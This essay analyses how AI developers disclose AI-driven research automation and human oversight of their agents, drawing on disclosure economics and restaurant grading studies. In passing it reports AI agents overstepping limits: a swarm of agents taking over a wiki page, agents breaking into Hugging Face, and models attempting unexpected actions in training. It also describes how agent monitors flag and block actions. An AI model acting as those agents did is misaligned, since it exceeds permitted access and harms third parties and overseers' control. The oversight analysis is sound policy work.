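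Even with this flaw, OpenAI's success rates cover something that benchmarks miss, because they come from tasks that its researchers actually needed done. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data that economists would like from AI developers, including evidence of how autonomous systems perform on real problems in training language models. However, an AI classifier judged the successes in the September report, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

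### Can anyone rank the two firms?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a ratio of agent time to human time. Anthropic's appeared in an October report on its workforce, which Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises. In August, agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked about six times as many hours as the employees did, and in its research organisations the ratio was 19 to one. OpenAI's ratio for research in the same month was 3.1 to one. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Anthropic's research uses about six times as much agent time per hour of human work as OpenAI's.

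The two firms may have counted differently. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Anthropic assumed that people work 40 hours a week, added up the running time of agents and their subagents, and excluded waits of more than 30 minutes. OpenAI counted every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects, and its data covered most but not all use of coding agents. Either firm could raise its ratio without automating more work, for example by having agents start more subagents to check the same work.

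Even one firm's figure can be hard to interpret. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratio in autumn as 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, whereas Infobae gives 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. On Infobae's version, a researcher who works five days a week would have about eight agent-workdays for each day she works. September's 3.1 may not be comparable with either figure.

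Measures of how fast the firms' models improve don't allow a ranking either. OpenAI reported that its models had gained 16.4 points a year on its internal capabilities index since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured an industry-wide gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would put OpenAI's pace about 17% above the industry's, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains that the comparison is only indicative because the two indexes combine different tests. An outside review put Anthropic's pace at nearly twice its own earlier rate. Because OpenAI is compared with the industry and Anthropic with its own past, the two figures can't show which firm has sped up more.

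Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could use its own data to reproduce Anthropic's index, with a third party validating the result. If Google, Meta and OpenAI all did so, a customer could at least rank the firms. OpenAI's headline figures in November were instead success rates and agent use. In September, it had used Epoch AI's classification of research into six phases, from deciding what to do to communicating results, but not the AL0 to AL5 scale.

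Even with an agreed ranking, the audience would not know which end is better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the automation metrics Chan and colleagues proposed do not clearly show what value would indicate too much risk. It proposes testing whether people still understand the research instead. Two firms that each had AI leading 26% of their work could get completely different results on such a test.

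### Figures that describe oversight

Most of the published figures would stay the same if every human reviewer stopped reading carefully. The table groups the main figures by what they describe.

| Figure | Developer | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads 26% of R&D work (August) | Anthropic | Automation, with a person supervising to an unknown degree |
| AI wrote over 90% of merged code (November) | Anthropic | Automation |
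| 3.1 days of agent work per human day (August) | OpenAI | Automation |
| 46% success alone on two-to-four-hour tasks (October) | OpenAI | Automation |
| Software checks every agent action and blocks one in 47,000 (August) | Anthropic | Automatic monitoring |
| About 50 cases a week reach people (August) | Anthropic | Human oversight |
| People intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | OpenAI | Human help, which may include oversight |
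| 6% of R&D computing power goes to safety (one week in July) | Anthropic | Spending on safety |

Anthropic's monitoring figures give the most detail on oversight. Its software blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the software misses things. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000, or about 100,000 a week, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Only about 50 of them reach a person, or one in every one to two million. Engineers also supervise their own agents, which is not counted here and is probably most of the human oversight.

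A test with planted misbehaviour would reveal more than the blocking rate does. The evaluation organisation METR ran an exercise of that kind on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and lists it under March 2026 in its *Featured Research*. By August the agents were doing far more of the work, so the exercise doesn't show how well the monitors performed then.

OpenAI's intervention figure is the kind that all seven robotaxi companies withheld. OpenAI may have been more willing to disclose it because outsiders worried about AI research may find it reassuring that agents need people, whereas robotaxi riders see less human help as better. But the figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 40 of 100 tasks and people had stepped in on 22 of those 40, OpenAI would report 55%, however often people intervened in the other 60. OpenAI said in October that it monitors all its frontier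 reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations and its staff's use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Some of the best evidence about oversight is incidental. Anthropic's October workforce report, as Diario TI describes it, found that reading everything the agents produce in non-technical departments would take more than half of a working week, which suggests that many employees don't read it all. The report also found that agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person's next instruction. Someone with several agents waiting has a reason to approve their work quickly.

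The share of computing power that goes to safety is easy to mistake for a measure of oversight. Anthropic put that share at 6% for all AI R&D and 12% for the part that AI drives. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* describes these estimates as cautious, because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary described the same 6% to 12% as going towards "safety monitoring", but safety research on a future model would count towards the 6% even if nobody monitored today's agents.

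Oversight also includes choosing research directions. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of the initial-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are employees' recollections, which outsiders can't check, but they suggest that people's role in choosing ideas has begun to shrink in initial training.

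### Did one report prompt the next?

Anthropic included a staff survey about model use in a risk report in February 2026. In June, its *When AI builds itself*, the source of the 80% code figure, argued that public benchmarks can't show how far AI speeds up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. OpenAI's first report came in September, followed by Anthropic's index, its workforce report in October and OpenAI's second report in November.

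吕 interpreted Anthropic's publication much as disclosure theory would. Rivals that didn't follow might look as if they were hiding something, and a "disclosure race" could make the industry more open. But OpenAI had already started its own series. In September it said that it wanted to encourage a norm of disclosure and would keep publishing, and in November it described its new report as building on the earlier one. It also wrote that it was "heartened" by other organisations' work on measurement. A firm that felt pushed by a rival probably wouldn't say so, but OpenAI planned to publish regularly before Anthropic's index came out.

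Unraveling would also require firms with less impressive figures to disclose them. The evidence in 吕's survey of the rest of the industry consisted of achievements. The founder of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, said that agents had done most of the work of adapting GLM-5.3-Flash to Chinese-made chips within two weeks. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had proposed a circuit design that Google built into its next AI chip. Neither example shows what share of the firm's research is automated, and a firm can choose its most favorable example.

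Google and Meta have disclosed more in private. In February and March 2026, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot exercise in which each firm gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Customers can't compare figures that only METR has seen, so a firm can take part and still be among the firms that tell the public nothing about automation.

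Some disclosure came after an undisclosed incident became public. Days before Fortune (2026) covered OpenAI's September report, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed this. On 16 September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and released six. The wiki incident may not have prompted the promise, since the industry was already under scrutiny after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Still, outsiders are more likely to distrust silence after learning of a hidden incident.

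OpenAI wrote in both reports that AI developers should have to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. OpenAI would benefit from such a rule because it would see its rivals' figures too. It also reserved the right to protect "proprietary information", so it expects limits even on the mandatory reporting it wants.

### Investors and the worried public

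A high automation figure could raise a developer's value to investors and lower its standing with the public. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had described recursive self-improvement as central to the case for spending on AI, according to 吕. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Financial Express interpreted its workforce report in light of the planned sale. The report included much that would appeal to investors, such as a fivefold rise in code contributions per engineer between December and May.

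OpenAI's November figures would also appeal to potential investors. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, and the staff worked for the company that sells the agents.

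The same numbers can alarm people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% as evidence that people should take full automation within a few years seriously. Anthropic published the index in the week after an employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. To reassure readers, Anthropic stressed that Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area, and OpenAI wrote that nobody should read its reporting as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* had already noted that OpenAI's leaders had softened their language from fully autonomous research by 2028 to AI working "in tandem" with people.

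Anthropic's position resembles that of the firm Farrell and Gibbons describe, which addresses two audiences with opposite wishes. Exaggerating the 26% figure might please investors but would frighten regulators, so the public figure is somewhat more believable than a private claim to either audience would be. The prospect of frightening regulators does little to deter exaggeration if the firm wants both effects, as Anthropic may have. Five days before the index appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A figure that worries the public supports his argument, and it also gives investors evidence that the company's AI is unusually productive.

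Advocacy explains the publications at least as well as fear of looking secretive. Anthropic wrote that the world needed more information as it considered slowing AI development, and that Anthropic's own numbers would probably shift if firms coordinated on pace. A firm that disclosed to look more open than its rivals would want the public to notice which of them were silent, while a firm that disclosed to win a rule or an agreement would need its rivals to join in. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for something closer to the second. If advocacy is the motive, a developer that opposes new rules has little reason to follow their example.

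### What METR could see

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures remain closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure unless an outsider can examine the records. METR has examined Anthropic's. It accepts no payment for such reviews, but developers give it free access to their models, so it depends on the firms it reviews for the access it needs to review them.

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially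 before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR took the lack of reports as a sign that nothing had happened, whereas a sceptical buyer takes a seller's silence as a sign of bad news. METR's inference is reasonable if people who automate a field would want to announce it. It would be less reliable for a developer's internal research, because a firm that expected the news to cause alarm could keep quiet.

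Much of the evidence stayed private. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. The review did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, but METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report afterward. A critic with access can therefore improve a disclosure that customers could not have questioned.

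In its next and far larger review, between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

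METR's review also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' warning that firms might understate automation. Anthropic discloses more than most developers, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about unaudited figures from any of them.

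Unreleased models explain some of the gap between public and private estimates. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models that finished training between July and October. An outsider who tested only the products on sale would underestimate the pace of Anthropic's research and the capability of the systems its staff had to supervise.

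Staff opinion is much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier disagreed with Anthropic about how such answers translate into overall progress. Anthropic thought that doubling its progress would need about ten times the productivity gain it then observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough. Because experts differ this widely, a customer can't learn much from a developer's productivity figure alone.

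METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, and METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review, so a sceptical reader would particularly want to see that analysis.

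Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave two reasons for the redactions. Revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive, and it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The first reason is about a proprietary cost, while the second is about harm to everyone, because faster rivals would add to the risks that METR studies. METR said the redactions also prevented it from giving more precise estimates of the speed-up. Both reasons justify withholding a method better than they justify withholding those estimates, though a rival might learn from the estimates which approaches are worth copying.

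Redaction seems to depend on the subject. METR's earlier pilot with four developers examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions, and METR stated that the firms had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the report. The November review concerned the causes of Anthropic's speed. One would expect this contrast if firms redacted mainly for fear of helping rivals. But evidence about speed may also be more embarrassing to a company that is calling for a slowdown, and only the redacted text could settle the matter.

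The public can't apply Anthropic's own safety policy without such evidence. One threshold in the policy is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the review and thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic announced in November that it might soon cross it. A firm that decides both what counts as dramatic and which evidence to publish can delay admitting that it has crossed the threshold, without saying anything false.

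Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as those in the September index. McCandlish said that METR's review was separate from this plan. If the evaluators could publish a figure that Anthropic disliked, its claims about oversight would become verifiable, as unraveling requires. If Anthropic could redact their reports, customers would again have to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

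### Transparency over several years

The wider record shows no sign of steady progress towards openness. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria between the two years, so scores could have fallen even if developers disclosed just as much. The AI Agent Index found gaps in the safety information that developers publish.

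Developers can also change what they have already disclosed. In September 2026, researchers measured unannounced changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which firms say when they will restrict or pause their work. A customer who read a framework in spring and relied on it in autumn could be wrong about the firm's commitments, and she would have less reason to be suspicious than if the firm had never published one. Dated versions with a list of changes would let her see when a firm had dropped a promise about human review.

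## What mandatory disclosure changes

A developer that can quietly drop a promise from its safety framework can also stop publishing an oversight figure once the figure becomes unfavourable. A disclosure rule would remove that option, but it would leave some of the reasons for silence in place and could give firms a new reason not to count their reviews.

### What a rule does to each obstacle

In the market where proof cost $10, firms that reviewed less than 20% of decisions stayed silent, and buyers paid each of them $10. If every firm must publish, buyers pay $18 to a firm that reviews 18% of decisions and $2 to a firm that reviews 2%. Audits cost $1,000 per 100 firms instead of $800, and the extra $200 is a modest price for exposing the 20 firms with the least review.

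A disclosure rule can also lead firms to keep their reviewers. When each point of review cost 60 cents, firms below level 25 dismissed their reviewers, partly because staying silent saved them the $10 audit. Under a rule, they pay for the audit either way. Each point of review then earns $1 and costs 60 cents, so firms at every level do better by keeping their reviewers. But a firm at level 10 makes only $4 from its reviewers and pays $10 for the audit, so it might leave the market unless it has other profits.

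Disclosure rules can set a common measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have published ratios of agent time to human time that can't be compared, but a regulator could require both to use the same definition. Firms would then try to improve whatever number the regulator measures, much as robotaxi companies could improve their California disengagement rates by choosing easier roads.

Requiring firms to publish their level of oversight does nothing about those that have never measured it, because they can truthfully and lawfully answer that they don't count it. The law would have to require them to measure it as well.

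Trade secrets are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, an $80 firm with a method worth copying got $30 by staying silent. If a rule forced it to explain the method, rivals would copy it and the firm would keep only $20. A rule could exempt trade secrets, but then any firm with poor oversight could claim the exemption.

### When a rule wastes money or stops firms counting

If firms can prove their level of oversight for free and buyers distrust silence, a disclosure rule adds only paperwork, because every firm but the worst would have revealed its level anyway. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, describe this as a key result of earlier research: either firms disclose voluntarily or nobody prefers that they be forced to. The result depends on every customer understanding what a seller discloses. If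 too few understand, sellers may not disclose. A rule then helps the customers who understand, makes no difference to the others and harms the seller. This probably applies to oversight figures, since a buyer has to know why a catch rate on planted errors means more than a high share of approvals.

Mandatory disclosure can also leave the public knowing less, because firms that must publish what they find may lose their incentive to measure. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) weigh that loss against the benefit of making firms reveal bad news.

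An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for human oversight. An AI firm's potential customers value a flawless service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. Its reviewers are equally likely to be good or bad, and bad reviewers let through errors that cost each customer $40. The firm can learn which kind it has only by testing them. If serving customers costs nothing and the firm charges the most profitable price, it earns $25 per potential customer when customers know the reviewers are good, $9 when customers know they are bad, and $16 when nobody knows.

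A firm that must publish its result earns $17 on average if it tests, only $1 more than it would without testing. When few other firms test, a firm that may hide a bad result earns $25 after a good result and still $16 after a bad one, so the test is worth $4.50 to it. The test becomes worth more as other firms test and customers grow suspicious of silence, so eventually every firm tests and customers can identify those with bad reviewers. Customers and firms together gain $1.50 per potential customer from that knowledge.

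| Cost of the test | Disclosure voluntary | Disclosure compulsory | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | firms test | firms test | no difference |
| $1.20 | firms test | nobody tests | voluntary, by $0.30 |
| $3.00 | firms test | nobody tests | compulsory, by $1.50 |

At $3, firms under voluntary disclosure waste money on tests that cost more than the information is worth. Because of this kind of waste, Shavell concluded in 1994 that sellers should have to disclose. At $1.20, mandatory disclosure loses information worth having. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that either system can be better. They add that the choice makes no difference if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because the customers then have no use for the information.

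The problem would disappear if the state could also make firms test, but regulators often know too little to specify a good test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an American rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A rule requiring AI firms to plant errors would similarly have to specify how subtle the errors should be.

Most managers have some idea of how careful their reviewers are before anyone tests them. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners already know more about an asset than buyers do, compulsory disclosure is no longer optimal, and voluntary disclosure can be better. However, Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms differ in what they expect tests to show, customers will take a decision not to test as a sign of worse than average risk. A hospital would then think worse of an AI firm's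 oversight if the firm said it had never counted its reviews.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had compulsory and voluntary disclosure of restaurant hygiene at the same time. From January 1998, county inspectors gave every restaurant they inspected a hygiene card, usually graded A, B or C. Restaurants had to display the card only if their city had adopted the county's ordinance, and cities did so at different times. Jin and Leslie estimated the effects of each system in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*.

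| Change after the cards | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score (out of 100) | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of an A-grade restaurant | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Scores rose about three quarters as much where posting was voluntary as where it was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn against concluding that unraveling nearly worked, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a rule they expected. By the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants studied were in cities with compulsory posting.

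Revenue is better evidence of whether customers cared. Before the cards, a restaurant earned no more when its hygiene improved. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. So a rule can let people act on a concern they already have about hygiene, though it can't make them care.

Where posting grade cards was voluntary, revenue did not differ by a statistically significant amount between grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had emphasised the compulsory rule, so diners assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. A partial rule may therefore make customers less suspicious of firms that it doesn't cover and that disclose nothing. If a law made only the largest AI developers report their oversight, customers of a small supplier might assume that it had reported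 too.

The scores became less reliable after the cards were introduced. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation to help restaurants that had just missed an A. An auditor may likewise report that a client's human review rate is 75% when it is 74%, if the client would lose contracts at 74%.

The hospital result, the best-known of the three, has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) replicated it, then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks just before Los Angeles introduced the cards, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. The original method gave nearly the same "effect" in neighbouring counties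 that had not changed their grading. With a corrected model, the effect disappeared. The paper did not re-examine the scores or revenue.

Even the original data did not show that compulsory posting prevented more illness than voluntary posting. Ho and colleagues point out that both estimates were about 20% before Jin and Leslie added a second coefficient, and argue that it doesn't belong in the calculation. The comparison was also largely between two years, 1998 for voluntary posting and 1999 for compulsory.

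In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They concede that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have affected nearby restaurants. That is possible, but a fading regional outbreak would produce the same pattern, so the effect on illness remains unproven.

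Maricopa County, Arizona, is a better example of what a voluntary scheme achieves by itself. The county introduced voluntary grade cards for restaurant hygiene in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Hygiene grades are easy to understand and cost restaurants almost nothing to show. A voluntary scheme for oversight figures would probably do worse, because they are harder to understand and more expensive to disclose.

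The effect of a disclosure rule also depends on how the information is presented. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp added San Francisco's hygiene scores to its pages, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another. A law on AI oversight might likewise achieve more by requiring a warning on the contract a hospital signs than by requiring a report on the supplier's website.

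Restaurant hygiene is an easy case for mandatory disclosure because nobody prefers a dirty kitchen. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie doubted that a report card on health insurers would work as well, since some patients want the cheapest provider and others the best care. Insurers might also change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor. Ho and colleagues cite a study of heart-surgery report cards, which concluded that the cards had reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. An AI firm that had to publish its reviewers' catch rate could likewise send them easier cases.

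### What present rules require

No current rule in California, New York or the European Union requires AI firms in general to publish how much of their systems' work people review, though several rules cover human oversight less directly.

| Rule | What it covers | What the public sees | What only others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | The developer's written framework, with redactions | State emergency office: summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months |
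| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments modelled on SB 53 | A similar framework | State office: reports on risks and incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, Measure 7.1 | How a model is used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | At most a summary | EU AI Office: the full report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee the system and stop it | Instructions for use, for many systems | Authorities: technical documentation |
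| EU AI Act, transparency duties, since August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | The notice itself | Nothing further |

SB 53 comes closest to covering AI developers' internal research, but it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply by describing its approval process without saying how many changes anyone reviewed. The law does make developers' statements more believable, because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is small for the companies with the heaviest duties, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they removed, so readers can at least see where information is missing.

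Under Measure 7.1 of the EU code, a developer that signs must tell the AI Office whether it uses one model to monitor another, which could show that software is replacing human reviewers. Signing is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused in 2025. That refusal is weak evidence of poor oversight, since a firm may object to the code for other reasons and still has to comply with the AI Act.

The AI Act regulates how much oversight firms keep more than whether they disclose it. Firms that use high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's Omnibus law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028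 for those built into regulated products. Customers will learn from the instructions what oversight a system was designed for, but not whether the bank using it has enough reviewers.

A notice that a customer is talking to AI doesn't show who checks its work. But publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Silence usually suggests that a firm has little oversight to report, but here a missing label should mean that a person checked the text. That holds only if regulators catch publishers who skip both the review and the label.

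If nobody checks a report that the law requires, it is little more credible than an unchecked voluntary claim, and many countries are weak at checking. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

### Softer designs

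In February 2025, the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which relies on publicity. Organisations that develop or use advanced AI can choose to answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 24 submissions by late November 2025. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had submitted one.

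The organisations can't be ranked from their answers. The answers ran from 9 to 60 pages, and several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some questions had the form "Does your organization do X?", which careful and careless firms can both answer yes. Some of the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have.

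Bogen and colleagues explain why firms have little reason to do better. Careful firms gain little reputation from submitting reports if readers can't tell them apart from careless ones, and firms with gaps may resist any change that would expose them. Participants interviewed in an earlier study objected to a proposal to score the reports. Unraveling requires that readers can compare firms, so a framework that avoids comparison to attract more participants also removes the pressure to disclose on firms that stay away.

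A standard form could restore some of that pressure without forcing anyone to answer. It might ask every supplier for its review share, its catch rate on planted errors, who can stop the system and when someone last audited the figures. The publisher would mark each blank "declined to answer" or, if the supplier has no figure yet, "not yet measured" with the date when measuring will begin. Readers would no longer have to notice omissions themselves, which the laboratory participants and film audiences found hard. But if every firm declined, as the seven robotaxi companies did, no firm would look worse than its rivals.

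Outside reviewers can instead publish a verdict and keep the data private. This protects trade secrets, but buyers learn no more from it than from any other pass/fail certificate. DeMarzo and colleagues found that a social planner could do better than the market by raising the standard for certification. In the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a regulator who wants to inform the market prefers a less precise test, because more sellers take it and disclose the result. Buyers might therefore learn more from a rough measure of oversight that 50 firms accept than from an exact one that five accept. Bogen and colleagues would add which parts of a report someone audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Any reader could use these details without seeing the data.

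### Private disclosure and the rival who needs reassurance

Laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information to regulators or partners rather than the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reached this conclusion after reviewing 13 organisations and more than 150 documents. It found moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations among the leading organisations, but limited progress among the rest. The public still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

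Private reports can help a regulator act, and Charnock and colleagues' tiered approach relies on them for sensitive details. They are much less useful to a competitor deciding whether to keep its own reviewers. In the earlier two-firm race, a firm should keep its reviewers only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival has kept its own. A firm that puts the chance at 60% dismisses its reviewers even if the rival has proved to a regulator in confidence that it kept its own, because the firm never sees the proof. The regulator knows that the dismissal is a mistake but may not be allowed to tell the firm.

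A firm could learn some of what a regulator knows about a rival from the regulator's public actions. If the regulator would catch and publicly punish eight in ten firms that had dropped their reviewers, a year without punishment should raise the firm's estimate that its rival has kept its reviewers from 60% to 88%, which is enough. If the regulator would catch only one in ten, the estimate rises to just 62.5%, which is too low. Where no rule requires a minimum of human review, dropping reviewers is not an offence, so the firm learns nothing from the absence of punishment.

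A pass/fail verdict works better for reassuring a rival than for informing customers. The rival needs to know only whether the other firm keeps human oversight above some level, and it can learn that from a "pass" published by a reviewer it trusts, without learning how fast the other firm is moving. A shared auditor could even report only to the two firms, which would slow the race between them but leave customers and the public as uninformed as before.

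Industry averages, which Chan and colleagues suggest for some sensitive metrics, reveal more to rivals than to anyone else. If two developers report the share of their changes they review, and the regulator publishes only the average of 50%, a developer that reviews 80% can work out that its rival reviews 20%, while customers see only the average. With six developers, each can calculate the average of the other five but can't tell whether its nearest competitor is above or below it.
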